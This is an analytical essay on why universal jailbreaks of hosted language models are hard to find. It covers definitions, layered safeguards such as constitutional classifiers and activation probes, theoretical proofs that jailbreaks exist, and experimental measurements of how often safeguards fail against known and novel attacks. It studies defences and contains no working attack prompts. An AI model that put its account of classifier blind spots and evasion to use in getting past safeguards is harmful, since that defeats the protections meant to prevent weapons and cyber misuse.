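# Why a universal jailbreak is hard to find

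## What a universal jailbreak is and what it has to get past

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, the measures a developer puts in place to stop misuse. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train them to decline some requests, such as those for help with a biological weapon or an attack on a computer network, and many add automated filters and monitoring. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) note in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers keep finding ways around these measures.

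A universal jailbreak is a single reusable jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain, which is an area of misuse with its own rules and tests, such as biological weapons or cyberattack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found one for every system it had tested. The report covers models released up to October 2025. People disagree about how much work it takes to find a universal jailbreak for a well-defended model, and why.

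### One bad answer and a reusable method

Much of what people post online as a jailbreak is a single embarrassing answer. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a conference talk about AISI's testing, Davies says his team looks instead for a recipe that someone can reuse to get harmful and accurate information. The difference matters because serious misuse tends to take many steps. An untrained person trying to make a weapon would face a long series of technical questions, and one answer would not help them much.

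Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) lists three requirements a model would have to meet to give a non-expert serious help. Its answers would have to be reliable, because a non-expert usually cannot check a scientific claim. It would have to help with the vast majority of the separate questions the person needs answered. Its help would also have to be detailed, correct and specific, because general knowledge is not enough to carry out a technical procedure.

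To see how demanding this is, suppose a project raises twenty questions and a jailbreak has a 75 per cent chance of getting a good answer to each, independently of the others. The chance of twenty good answers is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent. At 95 per cent per question, it is about 36 per cent. This calculation probably overstates the obstacle, because real failures are not independent and a person who meets a refusal can ask again. But people often cannot tell when an answer is wrong, and then asking again does not help.

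The argument is weaker the more the attacker already knows. A professional hacker may be missing only one step, so a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks a specific behaviour and little else, could be enough. Under Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, a single output, such as a hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, may be severe on its own even if the technique behind it is narrow or unreliable.

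*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also describes "minor" jailbreaks, which are milder than narrow harmful ones. Anthropic's filters for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. A jailbreak is minor if it gets into that margin, or sometimes into ambiguous territory, without reaching the core behaviours that the filters exist to stop. The distinction is reasonable, but Anthropic had a stake in it, because it was explaining why a jailbreak that had led the US government to restrict the model was not serious.

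### Four senses of "universal"

A jailbreak can be called "universal" because it works across many requests, domains, models or versions of one model. Unless a writer specifies otherwise, the word usually refers to requests, meaning that the jailbreak works on most harmful questions in one domain on one model.

Working across several domains is a much stricter requirement. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a 2026 report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested four models from different companies in five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber) and counted how many domains each universal jailbreak worked in. They found universal jailbreaks on only two of the models. The jailbreaks they assembled at random tended to work in a single domain, while those assembled with expert guidance more often worked in three or more.

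An attack transfers when it works on a model it wasn't developed for. In the FAR.AI test, the other two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, resisted every attack in the collection, so none was universal across all four. But an attacker may not need a jailbreak that works on every model. FAR.AI points out in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that someone who fails with one model will probably try others. A jailbreak's failure to transfer therefore protects the public only to the extent that the less well-defended models lack the dangerous capability.

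A method that works today may fail on the next release, so a jailbreak's breadth also depends on how many versions of the model it works on. Timm and colleagues compared Grok 4.3 with its successor, Grok 4.5. The expert-guided search found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the older model and none on the newer one. In the other four domains, it found at least as many on the newer model as on the older one. This suggests that an update can block jailbreaks in one subject without blocking them in others.

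### Three working definitions

Even for breadth across requests, the main testers do not draw the line in the same place.

| Definition | Share of requests | Standard for the answers | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues (Anthropic) | The vast majority | Highly detailed and specific | One domain |
| AISI | "A range" of malicious requests | In testing, accuracy close to that of a similar model without safeguards | One model |
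| Timm and colleagues (FAR.AI) | More than 75 per cent | Operational help with the request | At least one of five domains |

Only FAR.AI's definition contains a number, but Anthropic set one when it applied its own definition. In the bug bounty that Sharma and colleagues ran, which paid outsiders for breaking the system, a universal jailbreak had to get answers to all ten of a set of harmful questions, with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. A method that drew useful answers to eight of the ten would pass FAR.AI's threshold and fail Anthropic's. Anthropic's wording has also varied. A later post describes strategies that work across "many queries", and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes a method that unblocks "a wide range" of cyber capabilities. Both phrases are looser than "the vast majority".

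The stricter the definition of a universal jailbreak, the easier it is to claim that nobody has found one, and the more harmful material may have leaked without counting against that claim. Participants in Anthropic's bounty, for example, extracted some harmful information without meeting its definition. FAR.AI's lower threshold has the opposite weakness, because it can count methods that are too unreliable to be much use to a novice. By the arithmetic above, a method that succeeds three times out of four is very unlikely to guide a novice through twenty steps, unless the novice can recognise the failures and try again.

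Most measurements also concern a single domain. The bounty was about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, AISI's best-known timings are for biological misuse, and Anthropic's statements about Fable 5 in June 2026 are about cyberattack. These results are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks that work across many domains. A method that works in every domain has to work in the best-defended one, so such methods cannot be more common than methods that work in that domain. The results don't show how much rarer they are. An attacker with one aim doesn't need the wider method, and an attacker with several could look for a separate jailbreak for each.

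### One request, several layers

A hosted model runs on the developer's own servers, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. Some checks happen before a user sends a harmful request. Claude Mythos 5 shares its underlying model with Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to selected organisations. OpenAI treats accounts more strictly if it assesses them as higher risk.

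In the design Sharma and colleagues describe, an input classifier then checks the request. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller, automated system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it scores as harmful. Anthropic trains its own on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. When a request is blocked on Fable 5, it goes to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice.

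If the input classifier lets the request through, the model may still decline it, because refusal training teaches the model to turn down harmful requests.

If the model does answer, an output classifier checks the answer as it appears. The version in *Constitutional Classifiers* scores the answer after every token (a word or part of a word), estimating whether the complete answer would be harmful. Once the score passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. It cannot take back what the user has already seen, so a late stop can still expose some harmful text.

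The last layer works after the conversation. Developers search stored conversations for patterns of misuse, ban accounts and use what they learn to repair the earlier layers. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customers' data from Fable 5 for this purpose. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* has a separate category, maintenance safeguards, for measures that keep the other defences effective over time.

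OpenAI describes much the same arrangement, with refusals by the model, system-level classifiers, and later detection and disruption. Neither company presents any one layer as reliable. Both hope that an attack that gets past one layer will be stopped by another, and how well this works depends on whether the layers fail on the same attacks. Three layers that each miss one attack in ten will together let through one in a thousand if their failures are unrelated, but still one in ten if they all miss the same attacks.

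Defeating one layer therefore may or may not amount to a jailbreak. SecurityWeek reported on a researcher who had got Fable 5 to keep answering despite its refusals. Anthropic replied that the classifiers run separately from the model, so overcoming a refusal does not switch them off. This is a fair answer for subjects the classifiers cover, but on other subjects the refusal may have been the only safeguard against a harmful answer.

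The layers differ in what they cover. Refusal training and account review can in principle apply to anything the developer forbids, while classifiers cover only chosen subjects. According to SecurityBrief Asia, the classifiers on Fable 5 cover offensive cybersecurity, biology and chemistry that could be used for harm, and distillation, which is the large-scale copying of a model's behaviour to build another model. These categories are narrower than their names suggest. For example, Anthropic lists fraud without a cyber element and thefts from cryptocurrency wallets as outside its cyber classifiers, although separate classifiers cover some of the topics on that list.

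Developers also set each boundary separately. Anthropic adjusted its biology classifier after the launch of Fable 5 to block far fewer harmless requests. The boundary is particularly awkward to set in cybersecurity, because a defender and an attacker looking for the same flaws in a program may type the same request. AISI suggests that subjects with few harmless uses are easier to defend for this reason.

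None of this applies to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. AISI notes that whoever runs such a model can cheaply remove its trained refusals and leave out the classifiers, and that the developer can no longer patch it. The question of why universal jailbreaks are hard to find therefore applies only to hosted models.

### Three claims about the difficulty

People who think that universal jailbreaks are hard to find give three main reasons. Each makes predictions that evidence could bear out or contradict.

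**Models and defences keep changing.** Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. If change is a real obstacle, working jailbreaks should stop working soon after a patch or a new model, and replacements should take at least as long to find. The claim would fail if old methods survived updates or needed only a small variation to work again. It also conflates search time, the effort needed to find a working jailbreak, with lifetime, how long the jailbreak keeps working. Fast patching shortens the lifetime but may not affect the search time. Attackers change too, so AISI advises developers to reassess even safeguards that were good enough at launch.

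**The most dangerous subjects have safeguards of their own.** OpenAI strengthened its protections for biology in June 2025, as its models approached the company's threshold for high capability in that field, and has since applied the same principle to cyberattacks. If these extra safeguards make jailbreaking harder, the same model should take much longer to jailbreak in a protected subject than in an unprotected one, and the gap should shrink when testers switch the safeguards off. Davies reports such a gap between biological misuse and other harmful requests, but biology may be easier to defend even without extra safeguards. If jailbreaks developed in unprotected subjects worked just as well in protected ones, that would be evidence against the safeguards making a difference.

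**An attacker must know a good deal about the target.** Sharma and colleagues evidently expect such knowledge to help, because they left some details of their design out of the paper for security reasons. If they are right, attackers who can see a system's inner workings or its classifiers' scores should succeed faster than attackers who see only the answers, and attacks built on one model should often fail on another. The claim would be wrong if outsiders with public material did as well as insiders. General skill at jailbreaking is different from knowledge of the target. Timm and colleagues found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks on the two weaker models with expert guidance, but they had not tailored the expert-guided set to any particular model or domain. Their result is evidence that experience helps, but it is little evidence of how much an attacker has to know about the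 target.

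## Why theory allows jailbreaks that are still hard to find

Several groups of researchers have argued mathematically that some jailbreak always exists. If they are right, defences that change, special safeguards and secrecy can make a jailbreak take longer to find or stop working sooner, but they cannot rule one out. The proofs depend on assumptions that real systems may not meet, and they do not show how long a search would take.

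### Proofs that a jailbreak exists

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P is the probability the model gives to a text. P₋ is its badly behaved component, P₊ is its well-behaved component, and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. Every sentence has a behaviour score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good).

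The main theorem has three assumptions. The weight α is greater than zero. The average score of the bad component stays at or below some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. And the two components are distinguishable, which means that in text drawn from the bad component each further sentence is, on average, more probable under P₋ than under P₊ by a margin of more than β on a logarithmic scale. Given these assumptions, for any small ε there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε, and it needs no more than

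(1/β)(ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4)

sentences. The bound is short because the right sentence multiplies the odds in favour of the bad component, by a factor of roughly e^β. On the Llama family of open-weight models, Wolf and colleagues estimated ln 1/α at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20, for traits such as agreeableness. With ε at 0.1, those figures give a bound of between one and seven sentences. Training that made the bad behaviour a million times rarer would add at most three more, if β stayed the same.

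The theorem covers only the model, so a separate classifier could still block the prompt or the answer. It guarantees bad behaviour only in the next sentence, and a detailed, correct technical answer requires much more than that. It also doesn't apply if α is exactly zero, as it would be if training removed a behaviour completely, although nobody has shown that refusal training does this.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues study classifiers, which they call filters, in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), later revised as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026). Their theorem on input filters relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computing time to solve, however many processors work on them. The revised version also assumes one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The theorem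 requires that the filter run much faster than the model and have no access to the model's internal workings, and that harmless prompts vary enough to hide something among them.

Under these assumptions, for at least one model, there is a way to generate harmful prompts that no filter of this kind can distinguish from harmless ones. The model has enough computing time to uncover the hidden request, but the filter does not. The 2025 version also has theorems that cover slower, more powerful filters, but these require the model to cooperate with the attacker through a secret or public key.

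Ball and colleagues prove their result for only one model, which they construct for the proof, and they concede that its behaviour may be contrived. They argue that one counterexample is enough because an outside body, such as a regulator, without access to a model's internals needs a filter that works for every model. That is a good argument about regulators, but it is weaker for a company that trains both the model and the filter, because the company needs to protect only one model and can look inside it.

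Ball and colleagues' theorem on output filters is stronger in one respect, because it holds even when the filter runs for longer than the model. But it applies only to harm that neither the filter nor the model can measure directly, and that may take far longer to assess than the time either has. They accept that an output filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. Their example of harm that is hard to recognise is a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. Explicit instructions for making a weapon seem easier to recognise as harmful.

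In Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), Gluch emphatically denies that anyone can align a language model from outside without understanding how it works inside. The paper itself concludes that safety must get at least as many resources as capability. Both statements go further than the theorem, which concerns the worst case. But the imbalance the theorem assumes between filters and models does exist. The largest Llama Guard model, a filter that Meta publishes, has about 12 billion parameters, and Ball and colleagues note that leading commercial models are much larger. They also report small experiments in which existing filters missed many harmful prompts.

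*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that no guardrail can enforce a policy against every adversarial prompt. Its argument extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof.

### Why existence does not settle search time

You can know that a key exists without knowing how hard it is to find. A four-digit lock and an encrypted file each have a key that opens them. Someone can try all 10,000 combinations of the lock in an afternoon, but trying every key of a modern cipher would take longer than the age of the universe.

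The same applies to prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible twenty-token prompts. An existence proof would hold whether one prompt in a thousand worked or one in a trillion. At one random attempt per second, finding a working prompt would take about 17 minutes on average in the first case and about 32,000 years in the second. These times are not forecasts, because nobody searches at random.

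Wolf and colleagues bound the length of a jailbreak prompt, not the effort needed to find it. Their proof obtains the prompt by sampling text from the bad component, which they acknowledge is not accessible in real applications. They also prove that most sufficiently long samples from this component would work, but this doesn't show how common working prompts are in the text an outsider starts with. In their experiment on Llama 2 13B chat, a substitute they trained themselves was good enough. The search may therefore be short for an attacker who can build a close substitute, but experiments are needed to determine how hard that is for a hosted model with several layers of safeguards.

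For the special model in the filtering theorem, harmful prompts are easy to find, because generating one takes about as long as generating a harmless prompt. This speed depends on the model being designed to uncover hidden requests in a particular way, and it does not carry over to a commercial model without that design.

A more recent theory has the same problem. Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, study small changes to the numbers that represent a request inside the model. They define "refusal-escape directions" as changes that move the model from refusing towards answering while it still interprets the request as harmful. They show that the parts of the network that would have to cancel these directions also produce useful answers. Removing the weakness may therefore make the model less useful, although this trade-off depends on their assumptions about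 how the model represents harm. But a user can change these numbers only by changing the words they type, and cannot move them in any direction they like. Calculating the directions also requires access to the model's internals, which a customer of a hosted model does not have.

### Two causes of failure

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the best-known explanation of why refusal training fails. The explanation is older than most of these proofs and less formal, and it proposes two causes.

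Wei and colleagues call one reason jailbreaks work "competing objectives". Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These aims are usually compatible, but when a prompt brings them into conflict, the model may follow the instruction or continue the text instead of refusing. They think a larger model would have the same problem, because the conflict is part of the training objective. The method used to train GPT-4's predecessors, for example, penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, even during safety training.

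The other cause is mismatched generalisation, where safety training generalises less widely than capability. A model learns its general abilities from a large and varied body of text, but learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples. It can therefore interpret and answer some inputs that look nothing like the ones it learned to refuse. Greater scale can make this worse. Some attacks worked on GPT-4 but failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could not interpret them.

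Wei and colleagues used the two ideas to design attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, both leading models at the time. They tried the most successful attacks on 317 harmful requests that they hadn't looked at until they had collected the data. The best single attack on GPT-4 got on-topic answers to 93 per cent of the requests, and the best on Claude v1.3 got 89 per cent. They also reversed or removed the part of an attack that was supposed to create the conflict. In tests of GPT-4 on a smaller set of 32 requests, this cut the success rate from 22 to 6 per cent in one comparison and from 25 per cent to zero in another. This is fairly good evidence that competing objectives helped those attacks succeed.

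The study has two main weaknesses as evidence about universal jailbreaks. The researchers counted any on-topic answer as a success without scoring its accuracy, so these methods were broad but might not have met the stricter definitions that Anthropic and AISI use. They also could not inspect how either model was trained, so they describe their confirmation of the two causes as indirect.

Later work supports parts of the account but does not settle it. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports experimental support for mismatched generalisation. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis and says researchers do not understand well enough why safeguards fail. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) concludes that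 jailbreaks act at several stages of a model's processing, so there is no single flaw to fix.

The two causes also apply unequally to the layers around a model. The first conflict largely does not apply to a classifier, because a classifier does not have to be helpful to the user. Its developer still has to balance missed attacks against false positives, the harmless requests it blocks. The second cause does apply, because a classifier also learns from a limited set of examples. Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, and Ball and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion from cryptography.

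### How shared causes make broad attacks possible

Both causes have more to do with how someone phrases a request than with its subject. A prompt that makes a model more likely to follow instructions may do so for a question about chemistry as well as for one about fraud, which is why a single method can work on hundreds of unrelated requests. Chen and colleagues cite studies that link refusal to a small number of directions in a model's internal representation. That link would help to explain why one method works so broadly, because weakening a shared mechanism would affect every subject that relies on it.

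*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) found that features inside a model that predict whether a jailbreak will succeed generalised poorly between types of attack, and concluded that jailbreaks exploit distinct features rather than a universal one. This is a problem for anyone hoping to stop all jailbreaks with one fix. It is only weak evidence against universal jailbreaks, because an attack can depend on its own feature and still work on every request in a domain.

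To see how much the sharing matters, suppose that a method has a 0.8 probability of getting a useful answer to each of ten questions.

| How successes are related | Chance of all ten | Chance of at least eight |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 11 per cent | 68 per cent |
| Perfectly correlated | 80 per cent | 80 per cent |

The method answers eight questions on average in both rows. If successes are independent, the failures are scattered, so the method usually misses at least one question. Raising the probability of success on each question to 0.95 gives it about a 60 per cent chance of answering all ten. If successes are perfectly correlated, the method answers either every question or none. A universal jailbreak is a case of high correlation. In the table, correlation matters far more for a test requiring ten answers out of ten, as Anthropic's bounty did, than for one with a threshold of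 75 per cent.

Retries reduce the difference. If the attacker can ask each question twice and the second attempt is independent of the first, the chance of getting all ten answers rises from 11 to 66 per cent. In the correlated case a retry doesn't help, because whatever blocked the first attempt also blocks the second. As with the twenty questions earlier, retrying only helps an attacker who can recognise a bad answer, and repeated attempts may get the account banned.

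Developers who build separate safeguards for each subject are trying to lower the correlation between subjects. A method that gets past a model's general refusals then has to get past a biology classifier as well, so its success on fraud questions is a weaker guide to whether it will work on biology questions. But all ten biology questions go through the same classifier, and a blind spot in it could let all of them through. Separate safeguards should therefore do more to stop jailbreaks from spreading across domains than to prevent a universal jailbreak in one domain, where they help mainly by lowering the 0.8.

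### When updates make a difference

Quanta Magazine points out that companies can usually fix a known jailbreak, partly because they can add a filter without retraining the model. Whether these patches leave attackers without a working method depends on how quickly the attackers can find another one.

Suppose an attacker spends T hours searching for a jailbreak, uses it for its lifetime of L hours, and then starts again. Each cycle lasts L + T hours, so the attacker has a working jailbreak for a fraction L/(L + T) of the time. The following illustrative cases use search times similar to those testers have measured, but the lifetimes are assumptions.

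| Search time T | Lifetime L | Share of time with a working jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | 720 hours (30 days) | 99 per cent |
| 100 hours | 72 hours (3 days) | 42 per cent |

Updates hardly matter in the first case, because even if the developer cut the lifetime from thirty days to three, the attacker would still have a working jailbreak 91 per cent of the time. In the second case, cutting the lifetime to one day would reduce that share from 42 to 19 per cent. Updates make a difference only when the search time is not small compared with the lifetime, so faster patching helps most when a developer's system is already hard to break.

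The model is crude, and most of its simplifications favour the defender. For example, it assumes a single attacker. If five attackers worked independently under the conditions of the second case, the chance that at least one of them had a working jailbreak at a given moment would be about 93 per cent. That chance would be lower if one patch tended to stop several of their methods.

The model also assumes that the attacker stops searching while the current jailbreak works. Someone who kept searching and found a new one every 100 hours would have a working jailbreak for 72 of those hours. A stockpile of unused jailbreaks could cover the other 28, since a developer cannot find a method in its logs until someone uses it. A new AI model might still make the stockpile useless.

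The calculation also assumes that the attacker learns nothing from one search to the next. This is doubtful, because Wei and colleagues found that the same principles worked on GPT-3 and GPT-4 even where the specific prompts had to change. If experience cut the search time from 100 hours to 50, the share would rise from 42 to 59 per cent. Developers learn too, and if their repairs doubled the search time to 200 hours, the share would fall to 26 per cent.

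One simplification, by contrast, overstates how often the attacker has a working jailbreak. The formula treats hours of work and calendar hours as the same, but a person working eight hours a day needs twelve and a half days for a 100-hour search. If each jailbreak lasts three days, that attacker would have a working one only about 19 per cent of the time. A team working in shifts, or an automated search, would come closer to the original figure.

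The share of time is also the wrong measure for some attackers. A criminal running a continuing fraud needs access most days, so frequent interruptions would be costly. But someone who only needs answers to twenty questions may get them all in one afternoon, and a patch three days later would not take those answers away.

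## Experiments with safeguards built for one subject

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each built classifiers that run during a conversation and cover the most dangerous subjects. Their experiments come closest to directly testing whether special safeguards make a jailbreak harder to find. They also measure how much these safeguards hinder people with harmless questions.

### How a classifier learns one subject

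Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, from January 2025, start from two lists, one of forbidden content and one of permitted content. In the chemical-weapons version that Sharma and colleagues describe, the forbidden list includes acquiring restricted chemicals. The permitted list includes school chemistry, the properties of household chemicals and the chemistry of cooking. It also includes activities that share words with the forbidden ones, such as ordering a product online, purifying natural gas and getting access to a college laboratory. A classifier that learns from both lists can't rely on words like "order" or "purify" alone to detect danger.

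The permitted list includes phishing, counterfeiting and insider trading because this classifier is only for chemical weapons. Anthropic still wants its model to decline such requests, but it relies on refusal training for that.

Language models then turn the lists into training data. A "helpful-only" model, which has no training to refuse, writes requests in each category and then harmful and harmless answers to them. A filter removes any refusals. Software makes variants of each example by translating it, paraphrasing it or combining it with known jailbreaks. The variants keep the example's meaning and therefore its label. The team also adds harmless conversations collected from contractors. Because the examples come from written lists, the team can move to a new subject by rewriting the lists, without gathering real cases of misuse.

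The permitted list improved security as well as convenience. Including examples generated from it made the classifiers over 40 per cent more robust. This is probably because the team sets the blocking threshold to keep false positives below a fixed limit. If a classifier gives school chemistry a high score, the team has to raise the threshold to allow it, which also lets more attacks through.

### Scoring an answer before it is finished

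The output classifier has a harder task than the input classifier, because it scores an answer after every token but each training example has only one label for the whole answer. Training minimises this loss:

L = λ · L_NTP + Σₖ L_BCE(y, pₖ)

The sum runs over every position k in the answer. The label y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and pₖ is the classifier's estimate, after k tokens, of the probability that y is 1. L_BCE is the binary cross-entropy, which equals −ln pₖ for a harmful answer and −ln(1 − pₖ) for a harmless one. If the answer is harmful, an estimate of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss and an estimate of 0.1 adds about 2.3. L_NTP measures how badly the network predicts the next token, the task it originally learned. This term discourages the network from losing its general knowledge of language as it fits the new examples, and λ sets the term's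 weight.

Because a single high score ends the answer, Sharma and colleagues change what pₖ means during training. It starts as the score at position k, which keeps training stable. By three-quarters of the way through training, it has become the highest score up to position k.

The team measured how often the output classifier blocked an answer too late. They took 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts and cut off each blocked answer at the point where the classifier would have stopped it. In 117 cases, about 1.2 per cent of the total, the text before the cut was already harmful.

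### The automated test and its costs

In the main test, the team added the chemical-weapons classifiers to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and made 5,681 jailbreak attempts on ten questions. The attempts used methods that the team had kept out of the training variants, and all had worked on a model without safeguards. An attempt counted as a success if the answer covered at least a quarter of the topics in an unrestricted answer, including at least two harmful ones.

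The classifiers raised the share of attempts refused from 14 per cent to more than 95 per cent. No single method got answers to all ten questions. On 5,000 random conversations from Anthropic's Claude.ai service, the classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also added 23.7 per cent to the computation needed to run the model.

These figures do not describe the system that people attacked in Anthropic's bug bounty. That system, which covered four kinds of weapon, survived a long human attack but refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which would be intolerable in a product. An improved version for the same four subjects had a false-positive rate of about 1.74 per cent, but the bounty hunters never attacked it. The 2025 paper therefore describes systems that were practical to use, but does not show that any of them would survive a similar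 attack.

The team replayed a sample of the bounty hunters' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. Most of these prompts were weak, and even the helpful-only model gave a sufficiently detailed answer to only about 16 per cent of them. Refusal training reduced that to about 14 per cent, an input classifier to 2 per cent, and both classifiers together to 0.5 per cent, so nearly all of the protection in this comparison came from the classifiers. But a replay, like the main test, uses a fixed set of attacks, whereas a real attacker can see what the system blocks and try something else.

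### A cheaper design in 2026

The output classifier of 2025 judged an answer without seeing the request, and some answers look harmless until you know the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with an "exchange classifier", which first judges the request alone and then judges it together with the answer as it is generated. Human attackers found fewer serious weaknesses in this version, but it needed 50 per cent more computation than the older design.

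The team reduced the compute needed by using a cascade, in which a small classifier checks everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a better one. The small classifier can raise many false alarms, because an alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal. In the first cascade, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the better one and passed on about a tenth of the traffic. That works out to about 43 per cent of the compute needed to send everything to the better classifier (1/3 + 1/10). Newer models and better engineering brought the total reduction to a factor of 5.4.

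A further saving came from linear probes. While a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent what it has read and written. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds them up:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability. The model has already calculated a, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, roughly 20,000 times as many.

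Probes also needed a different loss. Suppose two answers open with the same paragraph on laboratory safety, and only one of them goes on to forbidden material. If every position counts equally, training pushes the score for that paragraph up in one case and down in the other, and the probe settles on about 0.5 for text that is perfectly harmless. Cunningham and colleagues first average the raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token cannot trigger an alarm. They then weight the loss at each position t by

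wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ/τ)

where zₜ is the averaged score, the sum runs over all positions, and τ controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. With τ at 1, as in their experiments, a position with a score of 2 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −4. A low score early in an answer that later turns harmful therefore costs almost nothing in training, but a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange costs a great deal.

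In the finished system, a probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The system combines their scores, giving each nearly equal weight. This works better than using either alone, apparently because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. On a set of jailbreak attempts, the scores of a probe and a separate classifier were less closely correlated than the scores of two separate classifiers.

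| Anthropic system | Computation (older design = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073 per cent |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038 per cent |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036 per cent |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 0.050 per cent |

Anthropic describes the final system as 40 times cheaper, relative to its own exchange classifier, the most expensive system in the table. The final system is about 29 times cheaper than the older design. If the older design added about 24 per cent to the cost of running a model, as in 2025, the new one would add less than 1 per cent.

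The improvement in refusals is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues tested the final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month ending on 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of the traffic on for further checking, and the whole system flagged 0.05 per cent of requests. They compare this with the 0.38 per cent reported in the 2025 paper. But their own rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073 per cent, so most of the fall seems to have come from better training and thresholds rather than the new structure. The final system also flagged slightly more than either of the two systems before it. The flag rate includes any real misuse that the system caught, so it is not quite a false-positive rate.

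### Similar systems at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI deployed a cascade in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its assistant that can browse the web and run programs. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a fast classifier checks whether the content is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model sorts it into one of three categories. "Biological weaponization" covers help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use, "high risk dual use" covers practical help that could serve either a vaccine or a weapon, and "low risk dual use" covers general explanations. The checks run on all the agent's traffic, including its calls to outside tools.

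OpenAI's fast classifier checks only whether the topic is biology, whereas Anthropic's probe checks for signs of harm. A topic is probably easier to recognise than a harmful purpose, so OpenAI's check should be harder to get past. However, every harmless biology question also goes to the expensive model. This is affordable if few users ask about biology, but the approach would save much less in a subject many users ask about, such as programming.

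OpenAI moved closer to Anthropic's method for cyberattacks when it added activation classifiers with GPT-5.6. Like probes, these classifiers read a model's internal activity. OpenAI also runs such classifiers at every token in a separate system that monitors its own agents, and passes possible problems to automated investigators that use more compute.

The most detailed public figures on cyber misuse come from Google DeepMind. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The company has since put probes of this kind into the public versions of Gemini. The experiments covered only requests, not answers. They compared the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to act as a classifier, which costs more than 10,000 times as much to run as the probes.

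| Kind of error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 0.7 per cent | 0.3 per cent |
| Legitimate short security questions flagged | 6.7 per cent | 14.1 per cent |
| Legitimate longer security conversations flagged | 11.5 per cent | 19.7 per cent |
| Plain short attack requests missed | 8.6 per cent | 8.6 per cent |
| Attacks using published jailbreaks missed | 2.4 per cent | 8.7 per cent |
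| New attacks written by Gemini 2.5 Pro missed | 42.5 per cent | 20.7 per cent |

A cascade that used Flash only when the probe's result was inconclusive cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone and did slightly better, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

The last two rows of the table show that a safeguard can do well against known attacks and much worse against new ones. The probe missed 2.4 per cent of the attacks that used published jailbreaks and 42.5 per cent of those that a language model wrote for the experiment. A more elaborate method that revised its attempts did no better than a single try, so the new attacks did not need a long search. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. Anthropic's 95 per cent figure is for a different system and subject. Its held-out attacks included new ones, but the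 same team chose the attacks and built the defence.

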